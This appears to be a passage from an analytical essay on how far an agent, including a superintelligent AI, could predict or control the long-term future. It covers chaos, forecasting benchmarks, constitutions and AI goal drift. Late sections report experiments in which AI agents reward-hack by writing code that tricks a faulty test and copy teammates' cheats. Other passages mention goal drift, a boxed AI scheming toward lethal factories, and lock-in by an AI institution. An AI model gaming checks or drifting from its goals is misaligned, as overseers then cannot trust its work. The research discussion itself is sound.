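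Sawada's formula for how long control lasts has the same form as the one for the prediction horizon, so suppressing errors ten times more strongly adds at most about 2.3/λ to that time. When an agent controls only part of a chaotic system, extra power can therefore extend control as little as extra precision extends prediction. The result assumes that the controller follows one target throughout. Control might last much longer if the controller chose a new target every few hours that matched the real weather outside the region, but Sawada's experiment doesn't test this.

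### Where feedback fails

An agent can lose control of a system that it observes perfectly if its corrections are too weak. In the model with a = 5, suppose no correction can be larger than U. Once x exceeds U/4, even the largest correction leaves the next value, 5x − U, larger than x, and x keeps growing. Good measurement partly makes up for weak corrections, because the controller can act while the deviation is still small, but it doesn't help against a single shock larger than U/4.

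Missed observations can also make control fail. Each one multiplies the squared error by 25, so the average squared error grows without limit if the controller misses more than 1 in 25 observations. This threshold is an example of the critical loss rate that Minero and colleagues derive. For a system whose errors grow by only 10 per cent per step, the critical rate is about 83 per cent. An agent that often misses observations can therefore still control a system whose errors grow slowly.

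Delay has a similar effect. If corrections take effect three steps late, each disturbance grows 125-fold before the controller can counter it. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) offers a partial remedy for systems that move faster than the equipment controlling them, by calculating each nudge one or more cycles early. The commenter who tied control to prediction was right to the extent that an agent has to predict as far ahead as its feedback delay plus the time its corrections take to work. That could be a very long time for an agent whose signals must cross light-years.

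People create a further difficulty because they notice attempts to steer them and react. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can disappear once a government tries to exploit them. For example, surprise inflation may have tended to reduce unemployment, but if a government creates inflation regularly, workers come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the benefit fades. In the model, this is like the effect of u changing each time the controller learns it. People's reactions can also help. If firms and workers believe that a central bank will keep inflation at 2 per cent, they set prices and wages accordingly, and the bank has less correcting to do. An agent therefore has an easier task if people accept its aims than if it has to deceive them.

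Opponents can try to cancel the agent's corrections. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that an opponent that observes and reacts faster than the agent can do this with much less intelligence. The opponent can also make itself unpredictable by acting at random. If it chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin that the agent can neither see nor influence, the agent will guess correctly half the time, however intelligent it is. This protects the opponent only if it still has a choice to make, and the same commenter acknowledged that the agent might disable the opponent instead of predicting it.

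The physicist David Wolpert proved in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) that some limits on prediction would apply even in a universe without chaos or randomness. No device that answers questions about the universe it is part of can be right about everything, because it can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Two such devices that can each be set up independently also can't both be able to predict each other. Suppose the first must say whether the second will answer yes, and the second must say whether the first will answer no. If the first is right, their answers match, and if the second is right, their answers differ, so at least one is wrong. Wolpert extends these results to control.

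The second theorem rules out a world containing two agents that each completely control the other. But neither theorem gives much reason to doubt that a single agent could control the broad features of the future. The theorems show that every device fails at something, and the examples in the proofs are questions about the devices' own answers.

### One push or continued steering

The comment about faster opponents also suggested an exception, which is that a small intervention might have a lasting effect if it created something that could observe and make corrections on the agent's behalf. Flint's question about Conway's Game of Life is a precise version of this idea.

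Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) imagines a huge grid filled at random, except for one small region that a designer can arrange freely before the game begins. Flint asks whether the designer could choose a pattern for that region that would make the entire grid show, say, a giant smiley face after some enormous number of steps.

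The designer acts once, without knowing what is in the rest of the grid. If the pattern just sent out a disturbance, the effects would depend on every random cell it met, and the designer couldn't predict them. To succeed, the pattern has to keep steering after the designer has acted, by spreading, clearing away whatever is in the way and building the face. It would have to be what Flint calls an optimising system, which *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* describes as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances.

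Flint hypothesizes that any pattern able to do this would essentially be an AI, but a commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* doubted it. A random grid mostly settles into debris of simple, stable or repeating shapes. If there is a way to clear this debris, the same strategy would work everywhere, and a very intelligent designer could build it into a pattern that wasn't itself intelligent. This is an example of Ashby's law, since a world with little variety requires few responses. Enthusiasts have since looked for patterns that clear debris. When they reported on their search, no one had yet proven that debris could be cleared reliably, but they had become more optimistic that it could.

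The commenter's objection is persuasive for Life, where the debris doesn't adapt to counter the mechanism. In human history, a mechanism left behind would meet rivals and new technologies that its designer did not foresee, so it would need either a great variety of responses or enough power to keep its surroundings simple. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* has both, because its AI staff can deal with new situations and it can hold back change.

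### What chaos rules out

Chaos prevents an agent from fixing a detailed outcome far beyond the prediction horizon with a single action that leaves no mechanism behind. It also rules out any long plan whose steps are all decided in advance and depend on chaotic details, such as the boxed AI's plan to obtain lethal factories through one remark.

An agent that keeps observing and correcting can hold some feature of the world steady beyond the prediction horizon, for as long as it survives, stays in contact, has strong enough means of correction and keeps the same aim. So Barak and Edelman's point that forecasts become useless after a while doesn't show that control must fail over the same period. But the equations also give their argument some support. Once a controller has enough information to hold a simple system steady, more information helps little, so a superintelligent agent might hold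 inflation near a target only slightly better than a competent central bank does. Its advantage would probably be greater where it had to manage thousands of quantities at once, react very quickly, or invent a new means of correction.

Feedback also requires an error that the agent can observe now. An immortal ruler who wants her religion to dominate in a thousand years can check every year whether it still does, and respond if it is losing followers. A ruler who wants the people of that time to be as happy as possible can't measure their happiness now. She can preserve the laws or institutions that she thinks will make them happy, but she has to predict their effects, and she can't use feedback to correct that prediction until the results appear. Destroying something requires less prediction and less feedback. If an agent had made a species extinct and no record of its DNA survived, it would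 not need to predict or observe anything to keep the species extinct.

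## How fast forecasting skill fades, and what more intelligence adds

An agent that can't yet observe the outcome it wants has to act on a forecast. Barak and Edelman expect superior intelligence to improve forecasts less the further ahead they look. A proper test would compare a simple baseline, a good forecaster and a better one at each horizon, but few studies include all three. If the better forecaster loses its lead over the good one at some horizon while both still beat the baseline, forecasting still works there but extra intelligence adds nothing.

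### Weather, day by day

Weather is the easiest case to test, because forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it was right. A common score is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the seasonal average. For large-scale pressure patterns, leading weather centres score roughly 0.9 five days ahead and 0.5 ten days ahead. Better models, satellites and computers have extended useful forecasts by about one day per decade.

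A simple model of error growth shows what this implies for a better forecaster. Let e be the error as a fraction of its maximum, which is the typical difference between two unrelated weather maps from the same season. Small errors double every d days, and growth slows as they approach the maximum:

e(t) / (1 − e(t)) = [e₀ / (1 − e₀)] × 2^(t/d)

Suppose that d is two days and that one forecaster measures today's weather twice as precisely as another.

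| Days ahead | Error of the ordinary forecaster | Error of the better forecaster | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 14.3% | 7.5% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 57.1% | 39.5% | 17.6 |
| 14 | 84.2% | 72.3% | 11.9 |
| 20 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 2.3 |

The better forecaster's lead grows for about ten days, then shrinks. Extra precision helps most at middle range, because both forecasters do well at short range and both fail at long range. Barak and Edelman are therefore right that the lead eventually shrinks in a system like this, but it need not shrink from the start. Nobody knows when the lead would peak in politics or economics. If it peaked at ten years, tests lasting a few months would understate the value of intelligence for ten-year plans.

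*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the two-week limit on daily weather forecasts to the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz. The paper also reports an experiment that seems to break the limit. For past dates, the experimenters adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make its forecasts more accurate. With the best starting conditions, the forecasts stayed skilful for at least 33 days.

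These were hindcasts, and nobody could have found the same starting conditions without knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments probably also cancelled out GraphCast's errors. The same starting conditions significantly improved the forecasts of a different model, Pangu-Weather, but by less than they improved GraphCast's.

AI models may also be a poor guide to the limit of predictability. Selz and Craig found that tiny disturbances grew far too slowly in the AI model they tested, so it would wrongly suggest that the weather has no such limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate AI weather models. The 33-day result is good evidence that starting conditions matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast 33 days ahead from measurements available at the time.

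### Politics and family life

Long-range forecasts about human affairs are harder to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old ones are too vaguely worded to judge. It includes a precise forecast from 1980 that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4 per cent too high. But extending the growth rate of the time, about 1.8 per cent a year, would have given 6.4 billion, so the forecaster may have added almost nothing to a simple rule.

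In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts about features of the world that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts looked further ahead, on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range.

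The comparison with generalists matters because almost everyone scores well when change is rare. Suppose 5 countries in 100 will change. A forecaster who gives each country a 5 per cent chance has an average squared error of only 0.0475, even though she has no idea which five will change.

A likely reason for the difference between the two topics is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can recognise. A border may stay fixed for decades and then move within months when a state collapses, as happened to the Soviet Union three years after the first forecasts. So how long an advantage lasts seems to depend on whether early signs of the outcome are visible when the forecast is made. However, Tetlock and colleagues compared people with different amounts of knowledge, not different levels of intelligence. The result also depends on a few events. The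 specialists' lead grew when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they were rescored as if a nuclear war had happened.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results came out in 2020, compared different prediction methods using the same data. Its organisers had data on more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine, with thousands of variables for each. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes six years later, at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family would be evicted. The baseline was a standard statistical model with four variables.

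The best entries explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than the baseline. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so the teams mostly failed on the same families.

This is some of the best evidence for Barak and Edelman's view, because the teams used a wide range of modern methods and gained very little. But it shows only that cleverer analysis of those particular records didn't help. Sociologist Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had failed. They attributed part of the error to things the surveys hadn't measured, including events after the last survey, and part to having too few families to learn complicated patterns from. A superintelligent agent with the same records would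 face the same limits, but one that could watch the families, or learn from a hundred million others, might do much better.

### AI against expert forecasters

AI reached the level of the best human forecasters in 2026, at least on the questions typical of forecasting tournaments. The two were at parity on ForecastBench in July. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

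Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
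| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals, so the result depends on choosing good bots. Even so, the selected bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year.

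Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If they're right, the bots' scores should level off near zero even as AI keeps improving at other things. A clear lead for the bots would mean that humans had room to improve. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is true.

None of this shows how AI compares with humans at long-range forecasting. Most questions in a seasonal tournament have to be about the next few months. ForecastBench includes some forecasts up to ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so the first ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but argues that researchers still need to learn how its performance declines on other kinds of questions.

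One kind of forecast he discusses is conditional, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. An agent needs something like this to choose between actions, but even accurate conditional forecasts aren't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The Democrats win 70 per cent of the time in a weak economy and 30 per cent of the time in a strong one. The chance of a crash is 20 per cent in a weak economy and 5 per cent in a strong one, whoever wins.

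A perfect forecaster would then say that a crash has a 15.5 per cent chance if the Democrats win and a 9.5 per cent chance if they lose. An agent that worked to defeat the Democrats would not make a crash less likely, because the economy causes the difference. To choose well, the agent needs to know what its own action would cause. Experiments can show this for a price change or an advertisement, but nobody can run a country's next century twice to compare the results. A high score in an ordinary tournament is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can steer events than that it can predict them.

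### What a METR time horizon measures

The research organisation METR publishes a widely quoted measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR gives a set of tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its probability of success to that time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

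At that rate, a model would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, in less than two years, and 200,000 hours, or a century of work, in just under four. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The trend therefore does not mean that AI will soon be able to plan a century ahead.

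How much work a task takes has little to do with how far into the future its effects reach. A president can sign a treaty in a minute and never learn how it affected the following century. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so an agent can often test its work and correct it. Similarly, a programmer may spend 27 hours on a bug but know within seconds whether the repair worked. A time horizon of 27 hours is therefore impressive evidence that an agent can do skilled work, but almost no evidence that it can influence events decades away.

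Extrapolating the measure even to long projects is risky. METR (2026) warns that most tasks that take people months involve collaboration, while its own tasks don't. Time horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software. The measure also gives little information about reliability, which matters for an agent that must not fail. If a model's 80 per cent time horizon were a fifth of its 50 per cent one, the fitted curve would put its 99 per cent time horizon at about one two-hundredth of the 50 per cent one. If the 50 per cent time horizon were 27 hours, the 99 per cent one would be about 8 minutes. METR says it can't measure the 99 per cent level reliably with the tasks it has.

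Data from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is harder for AI than the tests are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with those from OpenAI's and Google's own records of research work. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ in kind, so these ratios can't be used to correct METR's results, but they are a good reason to distrust the extrapolation to months and years.

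METR also tested models on some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Barak and Edelman's distinction fairly well, since AI is strongest where someone can quickly check the answer. But a weakness in today's training methods needn't be a permanent limit on intelligence.

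### Running a business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson 2025) tests whether AI agents can pursue one goal through a long series of decisions. The agents ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the agent's working memory filled up.

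Later models are much steadier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The best models kept using their tools at the same rate all year and were good at finding or negotiating low prices. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

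In a harder simulation, agents use code to manage a fictional company's pricing, marketing and budget. Only three of the models tested, all from 2026, ended with more than the $1 million they started with, and a fixed set of rules beat them all. Like the four-variable model of family life, these rules are a simple baseline that sophisticated forecasters ought to beat. Here the agents' failure points to limited skill, because the rules' result shows that the agents could have done better.

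Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models run real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost about $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256 per business. New businesses often lose money in their first few days, so 77 hours is far too short to show whether any of these would have succeeded.

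An agent running a vending machine sees its sales every day and can change its prices the next morning, so the year-long simulation tests whether an agent can stick to a goal more than whether it can predict far ahead. The results mildly support the view that machine-run institutions could last, since the 2025 meltdowns were failures of persistence and the best models now avoid them for a simulated year. But nobody in the simulation tries to change the agent's goal, and a year is short compared with the periods that matter for lock-in.

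### Three sources of error

A poor long-range forecast can have three causes. The outcome may be partly random, the forecaster may lack information that exists, or the forecaster may use its information badly. For a forecast f of an outcome Y, the expected squared error splits into exactly these parts:

E[(Y − f)²] = E[Var(Y | F)] + E[Var(E[Y | F] | D)] + E[(E[Y | D] − f)²]

D is the data the forecaster has, and F is everything anyone could have measured at the time, including D. The terms on the right are, in order, irreducible uncertainty, missing data and limited skill.

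For example, suppose that half of all firms have a 10 per cent chance of failing within five years and the other half have a 50 per cent chance, and that nothing measurable could improve on these figures. A forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart should give every firm a 30 per cent chance, but she misjudges the average and says 40. Her expected squared error is 0.22, of which 0.17 is irreducible, 0.04 comes from missing data and 0.01 from limited skill. A perfect reasoner with her data would remove less than a twentieth of the error, while one that also knew which group each firm was in would remove almost a quarter.

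More intelligence directly reduces only the error from limited skill. It can indirectly reduce the error from missing data, if the agent invents better instruments, runs experiments or works out where to look. An agent can reduce the irreducible error only by changing the world, for instance by guaranteeing that it will rescue a firm, which makes the firm very unlikely to fail.

Researchers can separate these causes by varying one thing at a time. If more capable forecasters do no better with the same data, limited skill is probably not the main problem. This is roughly what happened in the Fragile Families Challenge, although its teams might have shared a weakness that a superintelligent agent would not have. If the same forecaster improves with more data, information was missing. The error that remains after both changes is an upper limit on the irreducible part, and that limit could fall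 again when someone thinks of something new to measure.

Nobody has done this for forecasts decades ahead, but AI could make it possible without waiting 25 years. Researchers could train several models of increasing ability on only pre-1988 text and ask them Tetlock's questions from that year. If the more able models did better at 5 years but no better at 25, Barak and Edelman's prediction would gain strong support. The researchers could then give the models government records that were secret in 1988 but are now public. A large improvement would show that the human forecasters had lacked information that somebody had at the time.

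Researchers running such a test would need to take great care to keep later knowledge out of the training data, and because they know how history went, they might unintentionally choose records that hint at the outcome. They would also have only one history to score the forecasts against. A forecast that gave the Soviet Union a 30 per cent chance of breaking up might have been better reasoned than one that gave it 90 per cent, and the break-up alone can't show which was. The researchers would need hundreds of questions whose answers didn't all depend on the same few events.

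## How long deliberate arrangements last

An agent that brings about the outcome it wants may not be able to keep it. People have established constitutions, dynasties and alliances to settle how things would be, but later events overturned most of them. How far into the future anyone can control outcomes this way depends on how often such events occur.

### Events that cancel a choice

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) offers a simple model in which an agent tries to put the world into a state it would otherwise have stayed out of, hoping it will remain there. "Exogenous nullifying events" are later events after which whether the world is in that state no longer depends on what the agent did. Some destroy what the agent achieved. Others bring about the same result without the agent, as when a reform that failed in one century succeeds in the next.

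If these events occur at a steady rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). Suppose that by aiming at the state, the agent raises its initial probability by p. Then

control after t years = p e^(−rt)

If such events occur at a yearly rate r, the average wait for the first one is 1/r years. That is 100 years at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and a million years at a rate of one in a million a year. At 1 per cent a year, the agent keeps 37 per cent of its initial control after a century.

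Uncertainty about the rate makes the expected duration longer. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that the rate is 1 per cent a year, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The average of the two rates, weighted by probability, is 0.99 per cent, which by itself would imply about 101 years. But the expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100 years

because the small chance of a very low rate contributes nearly all of the total. Tarsney describes the same effect as a risk that falls over time. If the arrangement survives for a thousand years, an observer can be more than 99 per cent confident that the rate was the low one all along.

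This is a weaker reason for optimism than it may seem, because the arrangement in the example still has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. An agent that wants to make an outcome likely should care about that 1 per cent, although someone who multiplies probabilities by enormous stakes may care most about the 10,100 years.

Tarsney thinks people fail to improve the far future because they lack knowledge rather than power. Someone with ordinary human abilities who knew the exact chance of every result of every possible action could write a book of instructions for the most important people and institutions. The book could include new scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that came true, to persuade them to follow it. No real agent could know this much about a chaotic world, but the example suggests that a more intelligent agent might choose longer-lasting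 arrangements, as well as being better at setting them up.

The model also assumes that the nullifying events are independent of the agent's actions. This assumption fits a philanthropist who makes a grant and then dies. An agent that continues to exist can lower r by defending what it has built. Even for human agents, r depends on what they are trying to preserve. Tarsney points out that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground could stay there for a million years, though nobody would benefit. He suspects that changes to institutions and values are easier to undo than the prevention of human extinction.

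### The lifespans of constitutions

Written constitutions are a good test of how long deliberate arrangements last, because their drafters recorded what they wanted and historians know when each one ended. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. They estimate that the average constitution lasts 17 years. Half are gone by age 18, and only about a fifth to a quarter reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median at 19 years. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones calculated in 2025 that constitutions had lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, compared with 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

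The yearly risk that a constitution will end changes with its age, whereas Tarsney's model assumes a constant risk. If the risk were constant, a constitution with an even chance of reaching 18 would have only about a 15 per cent chance of reaching 50. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post about the book, reports that the yearly risk peaks at age 15 and then falls by about a quarter by age 50. This may be because constitutions gain respect as they get older, or because the fragile ones fail early and only sturdier ones reach 50. But even sturdy constitutions end. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974, after 165 years.

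Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. A leader is less likely to do this if other people will defend the constitution, or if he can get what he wants by amending it. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend.

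The constitutions that last longest are the ones that later generations can most easily change, which is a problem for anyone who wants to control the future by writing rules. A constitution may remain in force after amendments have replaced what its drafters chose. South Korea, for example, has completely overhauled its constitution several times by amending it.

Much of a constitution's content can also survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced. By their count, the Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844, and it was authoritarian throughout. The lifespan of a constitution is therefore only a rough guide to how long its drafters controlled a particular feature of society.

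Individual rules can last much longer than the average constitution. Elkins and colleagues cite Mexico's 1917 constitution, which limits presidents to one term, and say that no president got around the limit in the next 90 years. This comes closer to showing control than most historical examples, because the drafters wanted the limit and presidents elsewhere in Latin America often removed theirs. But the limit lasted partly by chance. In the 1920s Mexico's Congress relaxed it so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Congress later restored the limit.

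### Rulers who don't age

If ambitious successors usually end an arrangement, a ruler who never needed a successor might preserve it for much longer. The economist Bryan Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if Stalin had become immortal, there was an 80 per cent chance that he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg disagreed on the same podcast. He estimates that not ageing would give dictators only about four more years on average. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he removes his rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting older. Most dictators lose power to the people around them.

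When a reader of the forum post *Forever Leaders* cited Sandberg's figure, another commenter pointed out that the average could hide a few very long reigns. If 99 dictators in 100 gained nothing from immortality and the other ruled for 400 extra years, the average gain would be four years. The average therefore understates the danger, since one such ruler might be enough to shape the long run. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives are one possible explanation.

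Sandberg's estimate applies less to a superintelligent agent than to human rulers, because it assumes that the ruler still depends on people who might overthrow him. An agent served by copies of itself would avoid this danger if the copies stayed loyal.

### Effects that last for centuries

Some consequences of human actions seem to last far longer than any constitution. In 2008 the economist Nathan Nunn found that the slave trade still holds back African economies. In 2010 Melissa Dell found that the boundaries of the *mita*, a forced-labour system that Spain ran in its Andean colonies, still affect poverty in Peru. Many similar studies report links between the present and the distant past that look far too strong to be due to chance.

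Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that the usual statistical tests make these links look stronger than they are. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so data on 250 towns contain much less information than 250 unrelated observations. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and generated two unrelated random patterns, one for a "historical" variable and one for a "modern" outcome. In repeated simulations, an ordinary test that should have found a false link about 5 per cent of the time found one 38 per cent of the time.

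They then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for the similarity between neighbouring places. Only two results remained statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For Nunn's result on the slave trade, the p-value (the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed) rose from 0.003 to 0.09 or 0.24, depending on the correction. For Dell's result, it rose from 0.001 to 0.19. *Understanding Persistence*, an earlier paper by Kelly on 25 such studies, found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effect by more than half.

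This doesn't show that the effects are absent. Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove individual studies, and that the available data can't settle whether the legacies of history are overwhelming or trivial. They argue persuasively that the statistics provide little certainty, but a historian might still have good reasons from other sources to believe in a particular effect.

Even if all these studies were right, they would be evidence of influence, not control. The slave traders wanted profit and the Spanish authorities wanted silver. Neither was trying to decide how rich Africa or Peru would be in the twenty-first century. To find evidence of control, a historian would have to compare many founders who wanted different things for the distant future and check whether the outcomes depended on what each had wanted. Tarsney suggests that the founders of family fortunes and dynasties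 may be an exception to the general failure of long-range planning, since some of them could predict their effects on distant heirs better than chance. But a fortune's survival doesn't show that the heirs used it as the founder intended.

### Goal drift in AI agents

A machine-run institution would need AI agents that kept to a goal for far longer than any human official serves. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal by giving them one in their instructions and then exposing them to competing goals. Some tests ran to more than 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, about the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and when their surroundings pushed them away from the goal.

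Newer agents keep to their goals better, but they can pick up drift from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares in a simulation with instructions to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, as if they were taking over its job, they often adopted its drift and failed to correct course. So an agent that would have kept to a goal from the start may not do so if it takes over from an agent that has drifted.

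Bad habits can also spread between agents that work side by side. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading AI models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that tricked the test.

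Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could look at a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, marked "accepted" or "rejected". When agents saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent of them cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Fewer cheated when the cheats were rejected, but in one experiment where an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

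Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents.

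Vaid suggests two explanations. A cheat marked as accepted may look like permission, and it also shows the agent a method that works. Both probably contribute, because agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones but still copied many rejected ones. Neither changes the underlying model, since every agent ran on a released model with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets). Checking the stored model for errors would therefore have found nothing wrong.

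Some results are more encouraging for machine institutions. When agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem.

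Together with the hedge fund experiment, this suggests that how much drift a successor inherits depends on what its predecessor hands over. Short notes may pass on less drift than a full history, but they also pass on less of what the predecessor learned, which is a serious drawback if the successor has to run a complicated institution.

The results also depend on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that this kind of drift isn't inevitable. But every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows how often cheating would start by itself in an organisation of AI agents, or whether a model that avoids it for a few rounds would avoid it for a thousand years.

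### When every copy makes the same mistake

Majority voting among copies protects a stored goal well if the copies fail independently. Vaid's figures show why independence matters. If agents working alone cheat 7 per cent of the time, and their lapses are independent, a majority of five will cheat only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If all five have seen cheating accepted and each therefore cheats 94 per cent of the time, voting raises the rate to about 99.8 per cent.

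An institution could prevent some of this by making the copies vote before they see one another's work. But isolation doesn't help with a flaw that was in the original. Suppose that with probability c a decision triggers a flaw that every copy shares, so that all of them get it wrong. Otherwise each copy errs independently, and a majority of n copies is wrong with probability m(n). Then

P(majority is wrong) = c + (1 − c) m(n)

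As n grows, m(n) shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. If a single copy errs 1 per cent of the time and half of its errors come from the shared flaw, three copies reduce the risk to about 0.51 per cent, and even a million can't reduce it below 0.5 per cent. If the institution makes one such decision a year, it should expect a unanimous mistake about once every 200 years. Not every mistake would be fatal, but any that changed the goal would act like the nullifying events in Tarsney's model, and adding copies would not lower their rate.

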